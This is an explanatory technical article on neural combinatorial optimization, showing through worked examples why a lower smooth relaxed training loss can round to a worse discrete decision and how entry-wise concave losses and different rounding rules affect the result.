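# Why a lower smooth training loss can give a worse discrete decision

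## How a smooth loss stands in for a discrete choice, and how the two can part

Combinatorial optimization is the search for the best option in a finite set that is too large to check one by one. An option is usually a long list of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a warehouse at each of several hundred sites. With n decisions there are 2^n combinations. For many of these problems, nobody knows a method that always finds the best combination in reasonable time, so people use methods that find good ones.

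Neural combinatorial optimization is the attempt to train neural networks to do this job. Networks learn by gradient descent, in which a program computes how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the loss, then moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that lowers it. This requires a loss with a slope, which a yes-or-no decision doesn't provide. The usual solution is to let each decision take any value between 0 and 1 during training, lower a smooth function of those values, and convert them to zeros and ones at the end. But the smooth function can go down while the final zeros and ones get worse. This can happen with as few as two decisions, a case small enough to work through by hand.

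### A problem with two decisions

Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1, with these costs:

f(0,0) = 0, f(1,0) = f(0,1) = 1, f(1,1) = −1.

Suppose we are deciding whether to build each half of a bridge, with 1 for building it and 0 for not, and we want the lowest net cost. Either half alone costs money and carries nobody, while the whole bridge earns more than it costs, so the best choice is (1,1).

The function f is the *discrete objective*, the true cost, which is defined only at vectors of zeros and ones. Here it has four values with nothing in between, so there is no slope to follow. Putting a network in front of f does not help. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation* that if the network's outputs are binary, their derivative with respect to the network's weights may not exist, in which case training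 cannot apply the chain rule it relies on. Some methods keep the binary outputs and estimate a slope anyway. Policy gradients, from reinforcement learning, draw random solutions and compare their costs, but the estimates are very noisy. The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces each random draw with a smooth approximation, which makes the estimate less noisy but biased.

The other route is to change the function. A *relaxation* is a smooth function on fractional vectors that equals the discrete objective at every vector of zeros and ones. For the bridge, one relaxation is

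F(p1, p2) = p1 + p2 − 3·p1·p2.

At the four corners, F matches the original values of 0, 1, 1 and −1. Adding p1·(1 − p1) to F gives another relaxation, because the extra term is zero whenever p1 is 0 or 1. But as Dughmi (2009) explains in *Submodular Functions*, only one function with these corner values is a straight line in each variable when the other is held fixed. That function is F, and it is called the *multilinear relaxation*.

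The same function can also be described as an average, and most of what follows depends on this description. If x1 and x2 are drawn independently, with x1 = 1 having probability p1 and x2 = 1 having probability p2, then F(p1, p2) is the average cost of the draw. For n decisions, the average is the sum of the costs of all 2^n combinations, each multiplied by its probability. Computing this sum directly is infeasible for large n. But Karalias, Robinson and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Set Function Extensions* that for several useful costs, including graph cuts and facility location, formulas give the exact average in roughly n² time.

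A *soft solution* is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, such as (0.1, 0.4), whose entries are often read as independent probabilities of choosing 1. *Rounding* is any procedure that turns a soft solution into zeros and ones.

The minimum of F over the whole square is −1, the same as the minimum of f, because an average of costs cannot be lower than the lowest cost. Karalias and colleagues prove that the two minima are equal for a broad family of relaxations that includes the multilinear one. A training run that reached the global minimum of F would have solved the discrete problem, so worse discrete decisions come from runs that end elsewhere.

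### Iterative rounding

*Iterative rounding* goes through the entries in a set order and permanently sets each one to 0 or 1. At each entry, it computes the smooth loss F once with the entry at 0 and once with it at 1, leaving all other entries as they are, and keeps the value that gives the lower loss. This uses the information in F about how the decisions interact. The simplest rounding rule, which sends everything above one half to 1 and the rest to 0, ignores that information.

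Start from (0.1, 0.4) and take the entries in the order 1, 2:

- For entry 1, F(0, 0.4) = 0.4 and F(1, 0.4) = 0.2. The lower loss is at 1, so x1 = 1.
- For entry 2, F(1, 0) = 1 and F(1, 1) = −1. The lower loss is again at 1, so x2 = 1.

The result is (1,1), the optimum, with cost −1. A threshold at one half would have given (0,0).

### One gradient step

Training now improves the soft solution. In this small problem, it can adjust p1 and p2 directly, without a network.

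The slope of F in the direction of p1 is 1 − 3·p2. Dughmi describes such a slope as the average change in cost when one entry switches from 0 to 1 and the other entries are random. Switching x1 from 0 to 1 raises the cost by 1 if x2 is 0 and lowers it by 2 if x2 is 1. These cases have probabilities 1 − p2 and p2, so the average change is (1 − p2) − 2·p2 = 1 − 3·p2. By symmetry, the slope in the direction of p2 is 1 − 3·p1.

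At (0.1, 0.4) the slopes are −0.2 and 0.7. A gradient step of size 0.2 subtracts 0.2 times each slope, so p1 rises to 0.14 and p2 falls to 0.26. This lowers the loss, the only measure that training uses, from 0.38 to 0.2908.

Rounding the new point in the same order starts with entry 1, where F(0, 0.26) = 0.26 is lower than F(1, 0.26) = 0.48, so x1 = 0. For entry 2, F(0, 0) = 0 is lower than F(0, 1) = 1, so x2 = 0. The result is (0,0), with cost 0. Although the loss fell by almost a quarter, this answer is worse than the previous one, which was the best possible.

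The probabilities of the four choices show where the lower loss came from.

| Choice | Discrete objective | Probability at (0.1, 0.4) | Probability at (0.14, 0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.6364 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.1036 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.2236 |
| (1,1) | −1 | 0.04 | 0.0364 |
| Average cost | | 0.38 | 0.2908 |

Before the step, a random draw had a 36 percent chance of building only the second half of the bridge. The step cut that chance to about 22 percent and moved most of the difference to building nothing. This is an improvement if the decision is drawn at random, even though the chance of drawing the optimum fell slightly from 4 percent.

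Iterative rounding, which was used instead of a random draw, had been returning that 4 percent choice every time because it handles the entries one after the other. Gradient descent uses the slope in p2 at p1 = 0.1, where the first half of the bridge is probably missing and the second half is probably a waste, so it lowers p2. Iterative rounding reaches entry 2 only after fixing x1 = 1. The first half is then certain, so the slope in p2 is −2 and building the second half is clearly right.

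More training does not fix the decision. A second step of the same size leads to about (0.10, 0.14), with a loss of 0.20. A third step would take p1 slightly below zero, so p1 stops at 0 while p2 drops to 0.0016. After the fourth step, the soft solution is (0,0) and the loss is 0. Both slopes are 1 there, so any small move back into the square raises the loss. Descent therefore stays at this local minimum, where the loss is one unit higher than at the optimum that rounding found before training began.

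### How often training helps here

Training can still help in this problem, depending on where it starts. The two slopes add up to 2 − 3·(p1 + p2), so each gradient step of size s multiplies the distance between p1 + p2 and 2/3 by 1 + 3s. With small steps, a sum that starts below 2/3 therefore falls until descent reaches (0,0), and one that starts above 2/3 rises until descent reaches (1,1). The start (0.1, 0.4) has a sum of 0.5, so it leads to (0,0).

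Iterative rounding in the order 1, 2 divides the square along a different line, p2 = 1/3, so the result depends only on p2. Entry 1 becomes 1 exactly when p2 is above 1/3, and entry 2 then takes the same value.

Most of the square lies on the same side of both lines, and training from a point there doesn't change the final answer. Training from a point in the wedges between the lines does. For a starting point picked uniformly at random, descent has a 1 in 6 chance of turning a poor rounded answer into the optimum and a 1 in 18 chance of turning the optimum into a poor answer. Training therefore helps on balance in this problem, but you can't tell from the falling loss whether it has improved the rounded answer, worsened it or left it unchanged.

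The order of rounding also matters. If entry 2 is rounded first, p1 determines the result, and both (0.1, 0.4) and (0.14, 0.26) round to (0,0). The step then looks harmless, but only because rounding already missed the optimum before it. Whether a lower loss gives a better decision depends on both the loss and the rounding rule.

### The general reason

*On Training-Test (Mis)alignment in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization* (Bu and Shin, 2025) describes this problem for the field as a whole. Training lowers the expected cost of drawing every decision at random with the current probabilities, plus a penalty for breaking constraints. The expected cost weights every discrete solution by its probability, but the test result is the cost of the single solution that the rounding rule reaches, which may have had almost no probability.

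The smooth loss and the discrete cost agree at the global minimum, but Bu and Shin note that this is little help, since many of these problems are NP-hard and training is not guaranteed to reach that minimum. In practice, one compares two imperfect soft solutions, an old one and a new one with a lower loss, and the new one may still round to a worse decision. For a multilinear relaxation, iterative rounding never returns a cost above the loss it started from. But the loss is only an upper bound on the rounded cost, so it can fall while that cost rises, as in the bridge example, where the loss falls from 0.38 to 0.2908 and the rounded cost rises from −1 to 0. Such reversals were common in a toy experiment with random costs, where Bu and Shin found that loss and rounded cost ranked two soft solutions differently in nearly four pairs out of ten. Solvers that learn by imitating known optimal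 solutions use a different loss but have a similar problem. *CADO* (2026) reports that the loss accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in final cost.

Training uses a smooth loss because gradient descent cannot work on the rounded cost directly. In the bridge problem, the rounded cost is −1 when p2 is above 1/3 and 0 when it is below. Its slope is zero everywhere except at p2 = 1/3, where the cost jumps, so the gradient gives no direction for changing p2.

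The four costs and the rounding order are the same before and after the step, so the worse decision does not come from a gap between training and test data, where a model does well on the examples it learned from and badly on new ones. More training data would therefore not fix the problem. Bu and Shin stress that a lower loss need not mean a better answer even on the instance used for training.

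Some solvers work in this setting, training a fresh network on each instance they solve. Ichikawa (2023), in *Controlling Continuous Relaxation for Combinatorial Optimization*, examined one of them, the physics-inspired graph neural network solver known as PI-GNN. One test problem was maximum independent set, which asks for the largest group of nodes in a graph with no two of them adjacent. Ichikawa found that as problems got harder, the solver often moved toward the soft solution with zeros everywhere, which selects no nodes. Training then stayed on a long plateau, and in the hardest cases it made no progress. This resembles the end of the descent in the bridge problem, but there rounding gave the optimum earlier in training, before further training lost it. Ichikawa's finding concerns only where training ends up.

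### The pipeline of Karalias and Loukas

Most of this work follows a procedure from *Erdős Goes Neural* (Karalias and Loukas, 2020). The title refers to the probabilistic method, which the mathematician Paul Erdős pioneered. It is a way to prove that an object exists by showing that a random draw has some chance of producing it.

Their introductory example is the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. If a fair coin toss assigns each node to a group, every edge has a one-half chance of running between the groups. The average cut therefore contains half of the edges, and some division must do at least that well. One can find such a division without randomness by going through the nodes one at a time and putting each in the group that gives the larger average cut over the remaining coin tosses. This is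 the method of conditional expectations, and it is also iterative rounding, starting from a soft solution with one half in every entry.

Karalias and Loukas replace the fair coins with coins whose bias a network learns. There are three stages.

1. A graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph, takes in the problem and outputs a probability p for each node. The nodes count as independent.
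2. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the expected cost of a random draw plus β times the probability that the draw breaks a constraint. The number β has to be larger than the highest cost any choice can have, so that breaking a constraint never pays.
3. At test time the program fixes the nodes one by one, from the highest probability to the lowest, always taking the value with the lower conditional expectation. (In the bridge problem this would put entry 2 first.)

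The second stage needs no solved examples, so the literature calls the approach unsupervised or, more recently, self-supervised. This is a large practical advantage because optimal solutions to hard problems are rarely available.

The maximum clique problem shows what such a loss looks like. A clique is a group of nodes in which every two are adjacent, and the task is to find the largest. The expected number of edges inside a random group is the sum of p_i·p_j over all adjacent pairs, and training should push it up. The constraint fails if the group contains even one pair that is not adjacent. The exact probability of that is awkward to compute, but it cannot exceed the expected number of such pairs, which is the sum of p_i·p_j over all pairs that are not adjacent. For a graph without edge weights the loss is therefore

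γ − (sum of p_i·p_j over adjacent pairs) + β·(sum of p_i·p_j over non-adjacent pairs),

where γ is a constant large enough to keep the cost from going negative. With a little rearranging, a computer can evaluate this in time proportional to the number of edges. The theory asks for a large β, but Karalias and Loukas got better training by tuning the balance between the two sums on held-out graphs. So even the standard loss is partly a matter of what trains well.

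On graphs from Twitter, the pipeline found cliques averaging 92 to 94 percent of the largest possible size, depending on how long it ran, and it never broke the constraint. Two networks of the same design were trained on older smooth relaxations, and their outputs were rounded at a threshold of one half. They broke the constraint on at least 78 percent of the graphs, and reached 79 and 81 percent of the largest possible size on the graphs where they satisfied it. The comparison changes both the loss and the rounding rule, so it is unclear which one caused the improvement.

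The same experiments also show the ordinary gap between training and test performance. On a family of deliberately hard graphs, the longer-running version averaged 91.5 percent of the optimum on its training graphs, 79.9 percent on new graphs of similar size and 73.5 percent on larger ones. Karalias and Loukas attribute the drop partly to overfitting. These figures don't show whether a lower loss on a given training graph came with a larger clique on that graph.

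Later work has applied the same pipeline to more problems. Karalias and Loukas also treated a form of graph partitioning, where the goal is to find a group of nodes of a given size with few edges leaving it. *Tackling Prevalent Conditions in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization* (Bu, Jo and colleagues, 2024) added facility location, where the goal is to choose k of n sites so that the total distance from every site to its nearest chosen one is as small as possible. It also added maximum coverage, which means choosing k sets that together contain as much as possible, and a version of graph coloring in which some of the conflicts are uncertain. Wang and colleagues applied relaxation and rounding to circuit design, where the cost function is itself a trained network because computing the real cost requires a slow simulation.

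This was still the usual approach in 2026. *UniHetCO* (Nguyen and Safro, 2026), which trains one network on several graph problems at once, says that most methods in its area produce fractional outputs, train on a smooth loss that agrees with the discrete cost at zeros and ones, and then apply greedy rounding or some refinement. Some of the people who developed the approach have become uneasy about that last stage. *Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints* (Karalias, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) says that rounding algorithms are often heuristics that "treat inference differently from training which may hurt performance". A follow-up, *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank–Wolfe* (Rafiey, Xu and Karalias, 2026), takes both the training loss and the final answer from one small set of valid solutions, and extends the approach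 to routing problems such as the travelling salesperson problem.

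## Writing a smooth loss that rounding cannot make worse

A relaxation has to equal the discrete objective at zeros and ones, but it can take any value in between. For example, if a single decision has f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, the function 2p² − p matches both values but has a minimum of −1/8 at p = 1/4. Gradient descent converges to that minimum, and rounding p to either 0 or 1 then raises the loss.

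The dip is harmless when there is only one decision, because rounding compares the two ends and correctly picks 0. It can cause problems when there are several, because rounding evaluates each entry while later entries are still fractional, and a dip can give those fractional values a loss that no discrete choice has.

Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters on the maximum clique problem. They took the usual loss and replaced every entry p with sin(9πp/2). This sine is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, so the loss is unchanged at every vector of zeros and ones. In between, the sine oscillates. It equals 1 at p = 1/9, so a node with that probability counts as fully chosen, and −1 at p = 1/3. If two nodes are not adjacent and one sits at 1/3 and the other at 1, the penalty for that pair becomes a reward.

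Wang and colleagues rounded the results of both losses by the same procedure. On Twitter graphs, the approximation rate (the clique size found divided by the largest possible) was 0.926 with the usual loss and 0.768 with the distorted one. On synthetic graphs, the rates were 0.787 and 0.702. Unlike the threshold comparison in Karalias and Loukas, this one changes only the loss. But the distortion both adds false minima where descent can get stuck and lets rounding raise the loss, and the test doesn't separate these two harms.

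### Entry-wise concavity

The property that rules out such dips is *entry-wise concavity*. A function L is entry-wise concave if it is concave along each coordinate when the other coordinates stay fixed. In particular, as one entry moves from 0 to 1, the function never goes below the straight line between its two end values:

L(p) ≥ p_i · L(p with entry i set to 1) + (1 − p_i) · L(p with entry i set to 0).

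The function 2p² − p fails this test at p = 1/4, where the left-hand side is −1/8 and the right-hand side is 1/4. A multilinear relaxation passes with equality because it is a straight line in each entry.

Entry-wise concavity is much weaker than ordinary concavity, which has to hold in every direction. The product p1·p2 is linear in each variable, so it is entry-wise concave, but along the diagonal p1 = p2 = p it equals p², which is convex.

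The proof that iterative rounding never raises an entry-wise concave loss is short.

1. Let L be the current loss and p_i the entry to round next. Let L1 be the loss with that entry at 1, and L0 the loss with it at 0.
2. By entry-wise concavity, L ≥ p_i·L1 + (1 − p_i)·L0.
3. The right-hand side is a weighted average of L1 and L0, so it is at least as large as the smaller of them.
4. Rounding keeps the smaller one. The new loss is therefore at most L.
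5. The same argument applies to the next entry, in whatever order the entries come. After n steps all entries are 0 or 1, and there the loss equals the discrete objective.

So the rounded cost is at most the loss before rounding. In the bridge example the loss goes from 0.38 to 0.2 to −1.

Karalias and Loukas had already made this argument for expected costs, where step 2 is the rule for averaging over two cases. Wang and colleagues noticed that the argument doesn't need probabilities. It works for any function with the right shape, including a neural network trained to predict costs.

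### Constraints and the size of the penalty

For problems with constraints, let g measure the violation. Wang and colleagues scale g so that it is never negative, stays below 1 on valid choices and is at least 1 on invalid ones. The loss is then f + β·g, with relaxed versions of f and g. Their theorem needs these conditions:

- f is never negative, and the relaxations of f and g are both entry-wise concave;
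- β is larger than the cost of every valid choice;
- training has brought the loss down to some value l that is below β.

Iterative rounding then gives a valid choice with cost at most l. Let x be the rounded choice. Rounding never raises the loss, so f(x) + β·g(x) ≤ l < β. If x broke the constraint, g(x) would be at least 1 and the left-hand side would be at least β, contradicting this bound. So x is valid, and dropping the penalty term leaves f(x) ≤ l.

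This argument does not use the condition that β exceeds every valid cost. That condition makes the target reachable, because a valid choice with no penalty then has a loss below β. Bu and colleagues point out that adding a large enough constant to f removes any negative costs.

The requirement l < β can be hard to meet. If a graph has 100 pairs of non-adjacent nodes and every probability is one half, a random draw contains 25 bad pairs on average, so the loss is at least 25β and the theorem gives no guarantee. Training must first bring the expected number of violations below one. The all-zeros solution meets the requirement without any training, because an empty set of nodes contains no bad pairs, but the theorem then guarantees only a result at least as good as choosing nothing.

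### The maximum clique loss on three nodes

The maximum clique loss is a constant γ, minus p_i·p_j for every adjacent pair of nodes, plus β·p_i·p_j for every non-adjacent pair. Every product involves two different nodes, so the loss is linear in each p_i when the others are fixed. The violation measure g is the number of non-adjacent pairs in the group. It is 0 for a clique and at least 1 otherwise, so it needs no rescaling.

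Take three nodes a, b and c in a row, with edges a–b and b–c. The largest cliques are {a, b} and {b, c}. The constant γ has to be at least 2 to keep the cost from going negative on the full set, which contains two edges. With γ = 2, the most expensive valid choice is the empty set, which costs 2, so β = 3 is large enough. The loss is

2 − p_a·p_b − p_b·p_c + 3·p_a·p_c.

Suppose the network outputs 0.5 for a, 0.9 for b and 0.4 for c. The loss is 1.79, which is below β. Rounding from the highest probability to the lowest goes as follows:

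- For b, the loss is 1.7 at 1 and 2.6 at 0, so b joins the group.
- For a, the loss is 1.8 at 1 and 1.6 at 0, so a stays out.
- For c, the loss is 1 at 1 and 2 at 0, so c joins.

The result is {b, c}, a largest clique, with cost 1. Node a had a higher probability than c but was excluded because it was rounded first, when c still had a 40 percent chance of joining and the pair would have broken the constraint.

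With β = 0.5, the full set would have a loss of 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5, lower than either clique, so the loss would favor an invalid answer. In this graph, any β above 1 gives the largest cliques the lowest loss, so the theorem requires a larger β than this graph needs. Karalias and Loukas tuned β on held-out graphs, which gave up the guarantee wherever the tuned value was smaller than the theorem requires. For cliques, they can instead go through the nodes in order of probability and add each one only if it is adjacent to every node already in the group. This always gives a clique, but the bound on its loss no longer applies.

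Even the way a program computes the loss can break entry-wise concavity. Summing over all pairs of nodes is slow, so a program can use the identity

sum over all pairs of p_i·p_j = ½·[(sum of p_i)² − (sum of p_i²)].

Because p_i² equals p_i when p_i is zero or one, a programmer who wrote p_i instead of p_i² in the last term would still get the right value for every choice of zeros and ones. But each entry would then contribute ½·(p_i² − p_i), which falls to −1/8 at p_i = ½. The toy experiment in Bu and Shin has a related mistake. Its cost includes terms that pair an entry with itself, and the printed smooth loss squares the entry in these terms, whereas the exact expected cost would leave it unsquared. With 50 decisions, this affects 50 of 2,500 terms, probably too few to explain how often the loss and the rounded cost disagreed.

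### Expected costs are safe to round

Every discrete objective has at least one entry-wise concave relaxation, the multilinear one. It multiplies the objective's value for each choice by that choice's probability and adds up the results. Each probability is a product that contains entry j exactly once, as either p_j or 1 − p_j, so the sum is linear in p_j and therefore concave. The sum has 2^n terms, which is usually too many to compute directly, so other objectives need their own shortcuts, as the clique loss does. The clique objective is a sum over pairs, so its average is the sum of the averages for each pair.

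Bu and colleagues turned this into a general method. They prove that the expected value of any discrete function, under independent draws, is differentiable and entry-wise concave. Weighted sums of such expectations keep both properties if the weights are constant. So one can replace an awkward discrete function with a more convenient one that is never lower and has the same minimum and minimizers, then take the expected value. The clique loss does this by counting bad pairs instead of checking whether any exist.

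Facility location is a good example, because the cost contains a minimum: each customer travels to the nearest open site. Suppose a customer has three possible sites at distances 1, 2 and 5, which are open with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The customer uses the first if it is open, the second if the first is closed and the second open, and so on. The expected distance is

0.5·1 + 0.5·0.2·2 + 0.5·0.8·0.9·5 = 0.5 + 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.5.

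For n sites, the formula takes one sort and n terms, while the full sum needs 2^n terms. The formula counts the case where all three sites are closed, which has a 4 percent chance, as distance zero. The penalty for opening the wrong number of sites must therefore be large enough to outweigh the resulting reduction in the loss.

The same sorting works for a maximum. In *AAC*, Le and Ngo (2026) choose which landmarks a route planner should store. Each landmark gives a lower bound on the remaining distance, and the planner uses the highest bound. Le and Ngo compute the expected highest bound and its gradient in roughly K·log K steps for K candidate landmarks.

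Natural-looking alternatives often fail the test. For example, when exactly k sites must be chosen, the squared difference between the sum of the probabilities and k fails because it is convex in each entry. This penalty can also be zero when the constraint is likely to be violated. If ten sites each have probability 1/5, the sum is 2, but a random draw opens exactly two sites only about 30 percent of the time. Bu and colleagues instead use the expected distance between the number of open sites and k.

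They also found faults in the losses of CardNN, a solver from 2023. To approximate the minimum, CardNN uses a softmin, a smooth weighted average that leans toward the smallest value, which is not entry-wise concave. For coverage, it estimates the chance that an item is left out as 1 minus the sum of the probabilities of the sets containing it, or zero if that is negative. If two sets contain the item and each has probability one half, this estimate is zero, but drawing the sets independently would miss the item one time in four.

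CardNN performed well anyway. On maximum coverage, its better versions tied with the method of Bu and colleagues on average, and on facility location they were about 5 percent worse than the best result. The two methods also differ in how they produce discrete answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. But it suggests that a loss can work well without the guarantee.

### A bound on each solution does not rank two of them

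The guarantee caps the rounded cost of each soft solution separately, so the loss can still fall while the rounded cost rises, as in the bridge example. It ensures a lower rounded cost only when the new loss is below the old *rounded cost*. For instance, if a soft solution with a loss of 10 rounds to a cost of 3, the loss must fall below 3 to guarantee an improvement. A training curve does not show this, because it compares the loss only with its own earlier values.

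### Convex losses and where they decode wrongly

The opposite approach is to design a loss whose global minimum is easy to find. A convex loss has no false local minima, so gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the lowest value from any start. *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models* (Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues, 2026) builds such losses for puzzles. A small network, constrained to be convex in the soft solution, scores one local rule, such as having a single queen in a row of a chessboard. The loss is the sum of these scores over all the rules. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the loss has no false local minima on larger puzzles either.

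A convex loss can have its minimum at a fraction, as 2p² − p does at p = 1/4. This is hard to avoid when a puzzle has several solutions. Suppose (1,0) and (0,1) are both correct and have the lowest possible loss. By convexity, the loss at their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is no higher than at either of them. Gradient descent may stop there, and a decoder that rounds at one half then has no basis for choosing between the two solutions.

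Roketlishvili and colleagues therefore separate minimizing the loss from decoding the result. They define a *decoder-aware margin*:

margin = (lowest loss among soft solutions that decode to an invalid answer) − (lowest loss overall).

Soft solutions on a boundary, where the decoder would have to break a tie, count as invalid. If the margin is positive, any soft solution whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than the margin decodes to a valid answer. For example, suppose the loss is 2p² − p, the decoder rounds at 1/2, and the correct answer is 0. The lowest loss overall is −1/8, at p = 1/4, which is fractional but rounds to the correct answer. The lowest loss for p ≥ 1/2 is 0, so the margin is 1/8, and every soft solution with a negative loss decodes correctly.

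A learned loss adds error of its own. Suppose it differs from an ideal convex loss by at most Δ everywhere, and the solver stops within δ of the learned minimum. Decoding is valid if

2Δ + δ < margin of the ideal loss.

The factor of 2 is there because the learned loss may be too high by Δ at the best point and too low by Δ at a bad one. In the example above, a model error of 0.05 uses up 0.1 of the margin of 0.125, so the solver has to get within 0.025 of the minimum.

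The condition doesn't show how to build a loss with a large margin. The squared distance to the answer works perfectly, but using it requires already knowing the answer. Roketlishvili and colleagues also prove that a fast method for building such losses, with margins that shrink no faster than a polynomial in the problem size, would solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, which hardly anyone expects to be possible. A particular instance may still have a margin, and for some decoders one can check this afterward using the slopes of the loss at a proposed solution.

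In their experiments on placing eight queens so that none attacks another, decoding a single run gave a valid board 13 percent of the time. Keeping the lowest-loss result from 64 runs with different starting points raised this to 100 percent. The extra runs may help because each run stops after 50 steps, and soft solutions with nearly equal losses can decode to different boards. They can't be escaping false minima, because a convex loss has none.

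On graph coloring, the method found conflict-free colorings for 29 of 100 small random graphs and 4 of 100 larger ones. Its answers on the larger graphs averaged fewer than five conflicts among roughly 200 edges, so its soft solutions were often nearly correct but rarely gave a valid coloring. An earlier non-convex method solved 11 of the small graphs and none of the larger ones. These counts don't distinguish decoding errors from errors in the learned loss or unfinished descent.

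A loss can be both convex and entry-wise concave only if the decisions don't interact. Such a loss is linear in each entry, so it is a sum of products of different entries. Its matrix of second derivatives therefore has zeros on the diagonal, and because the loss is convex, the rest of the matrix must be zero too. That leaves a constant plus a separate term for each decision. The bridge's two halves interact, so every relaxation of its cost loses either safe rounding or the guarantee that descent finds the minimum.

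Le and Ngo measured how much worse the results can be when a relaxation is hard to train. They prove that for one of their relaxations, the best soft value equals the best discrete value, but finding it is still NP-hard. They trained this relaxation with a straight-through estimator, which computes the loss from hard choices and the gradient from soft ones. Across 19 combinations of map and memory limit, the trained selections averaged 95.1 percent of the value reached by a simple greedy algorithm, where higher is better. A second method, which climbs the multilinear relaxation with a proven approximation guarantee, averaged 99.5 percent. Although both relaxations are sound, neither method beat the greedy algorithm on average.

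### When the cost itself is a learned model

When a trained network replaces a simulator that takes hours to run, as in circuit design, researchers can choose the network's form. Wang and colleagues compared three kinds: an unconstrained network, an *affine* model, whose output is a straight-line function of each decision, and an entry-wise concave model. The concave model computes quantities that are affine in each decision, sets the negative ones to zero, and subtracts the results, each multiplied by a nonnegative weight.

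One test was in approximate computing, which saves energy by using imprecise circuits. The task is to choose which of 15 arithmetic operations should use these circuits while keeping the error of the final output low. The table gives average values on test problems, including penalties.

| Cost model and training | Loss before rounding | Loss after rounding | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, trained directly | 4.41 | 9.31 | 6.98 |
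| Unconstrained, Gumbel-softmax | 4.23 | 7.27 | 6.57 |
| Entry-wise concave | 6.75 | 5.22 | 6.21 |
| Affine | 6.67 | 5.19 | 6.17 |
| Best possible | | | 5.36 |

The unconstrained models had by far the lowest losses before rounding and the worst decisions after it. Their losses rose during rounding, while those of the other two fell, as the theorem requires. The rows use different loss functions, so the first column doesn't rank the methods, but it does show that a low loss before rounding is weak evidence of a good decision when the shape of the loss is unrestricted.

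The restriction made little difference to accuracy on new data here. The unconstrained model fitted its training data better, with an error of 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the concave model and 0.19 for the affine one, but all three had errors of 0.18 or 0.19 on new data.

Circuit design was harder. Each design had more than 100 arithmetic operations, each of which could run on a digital signal processor or on look-up tables, small blocks of memory that store the results of logic functions. The goal was to use as few look-up tables as possible without exceeding a limit on the number of processors. Wang and colleagues trained the cost models on 40 designs with 200 allocations each, and tested on 20 other designs.

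The affine model fitted this data poorly because the version used included products of at most two decisions, while the real resource use depends on larger combinations. A multilinear formula with all the higher products could match any cost exactly, but it would be far too long. Wang and colleagues left the affine model out of the final comparison. Rounding would still never have raised the model's loss, but this guarantee would have applied to a poor approximation of the true cost. Their proof assumes that the model is exact when every decision is zero or one. If the model can be off by ε at those points, the bound on the true cost weakens from l to l + ε, which is of little use when ε is large.

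The concave model could represent more of these interactions, and rounding still could not increase its loss. It had the best average rank of the five methods, 2.35, compared with 2.87 for an unconstrained model trained with the Gumbel-softmax trick and 3.16 for reinforcement learning. Its lead was largest under tight processor limits, but three of the other four methods ranked ahead of it when the limit was 60 percent of the maximum. The affine model did better than the concave one on a simpler task, covering the nodes of a grid with edges of low total weight, because the quantity being minimized there is a sum over the chosen edges.

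## Choosing how to round

Entry-wise concavity makes iterative rounding safe, but other rounding rules may give better solutions. Different rules can turn the same soft solution into different answers, and they vary in how much computation they need and what they guarantee. Changing only the rule can affect results more than changing how the network is trained, so a test score measures the network and the rounding rule together.

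### Thresholding

Thresholding sets every entry above a cutoff, usually one half, to 1 and the rest to 0. It takes less computation than the other rules because it makes only n comparisons and never evaluates the loss, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the quality of the rounded decision.

In the bridge problem, the soft solution (0.6, 0.4) has a loss of 0.28. Thresholding rounds it to (1, 0), which builds only half the bridge and has a loss of 1. Thresholding also doesn't check constraints. If a problem requires exactly k choices, selecting the k highest entries always gives a valid answer, but there is still no bound on its loss.

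### Random sampling

Another option is to treat the soft values as probabilities, draw k complete solutions, and keep the valid one with the lowest discrete objective value. This takes k evaluations of the discrete objective and none of the smooth loss.

Suppose one draw has probability t of being good enough, by whatever standard we choose. All k draws fail with probability (1 − t)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

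1 − (1 − t)^k.

If t is 0.04, 50 draws succeed 87 percent of the time, and a 99 percent chance of success takes 113 draws.

The smooth loss gives a lower bound on t through Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average. Let l be the expected cost of a draw, including a penalty β if the draw is invalid, and assume costs are nonnegative. A draw has a penalized cost below l/(1 − t) with probability at least t. If l/(1 − t) is no larger than β, such a draw must be valid. Karalias and Loukas based their original guarantee on this argument. For example, with a loss of 2 and β = 4, a draw is valid and costs less than 4 with probability at least one half, so ten independent draws include at least one such draw with probability at least 99.9 percent.

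Guaranteeing a result closer to the loss l takes more draws. Using Markov's inequality, 463 draws are needed to be 99 percent sure of a result within 1 percent of l. At least one possible draw always has a value no higher than the average, but it may be too rare to find. Bu and colleagues remark that sampling can take many draws and some luck.

### Iterative rounding and the order of the entries

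Iterative rounding evaluates the loss twice for each entry, or 2n times for n entries. If the loss is entry-wise concave, the loss after rounding is no higher than the starting loss, regardless of the order in which the entries are rounded.

The rule also works when a decision has more than two options. The program tries each option and keeps the one with the lowest loss, and Bu and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a rule of this kind in *Congruence Decomposition with Neural Block Solvers for Large-Scale PCI Assignment* to assign identity numbers to the cells of a 5G mobile network. Two cells can interfere if their numbers leave the same remainder when divided by certain values, such as 3 or 30. The method splits the task into smaller problems, each of which sorts the cells into a few groups. A graph neural network outputs each cell's probability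 of belonging to each group, and rounding turns these probabilities into choices without raising the relaxed loss. On a real network with thousands of cells, the method left less interference than the strongest comparable method and ran twice as fast. This test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the rounding rule contributed.

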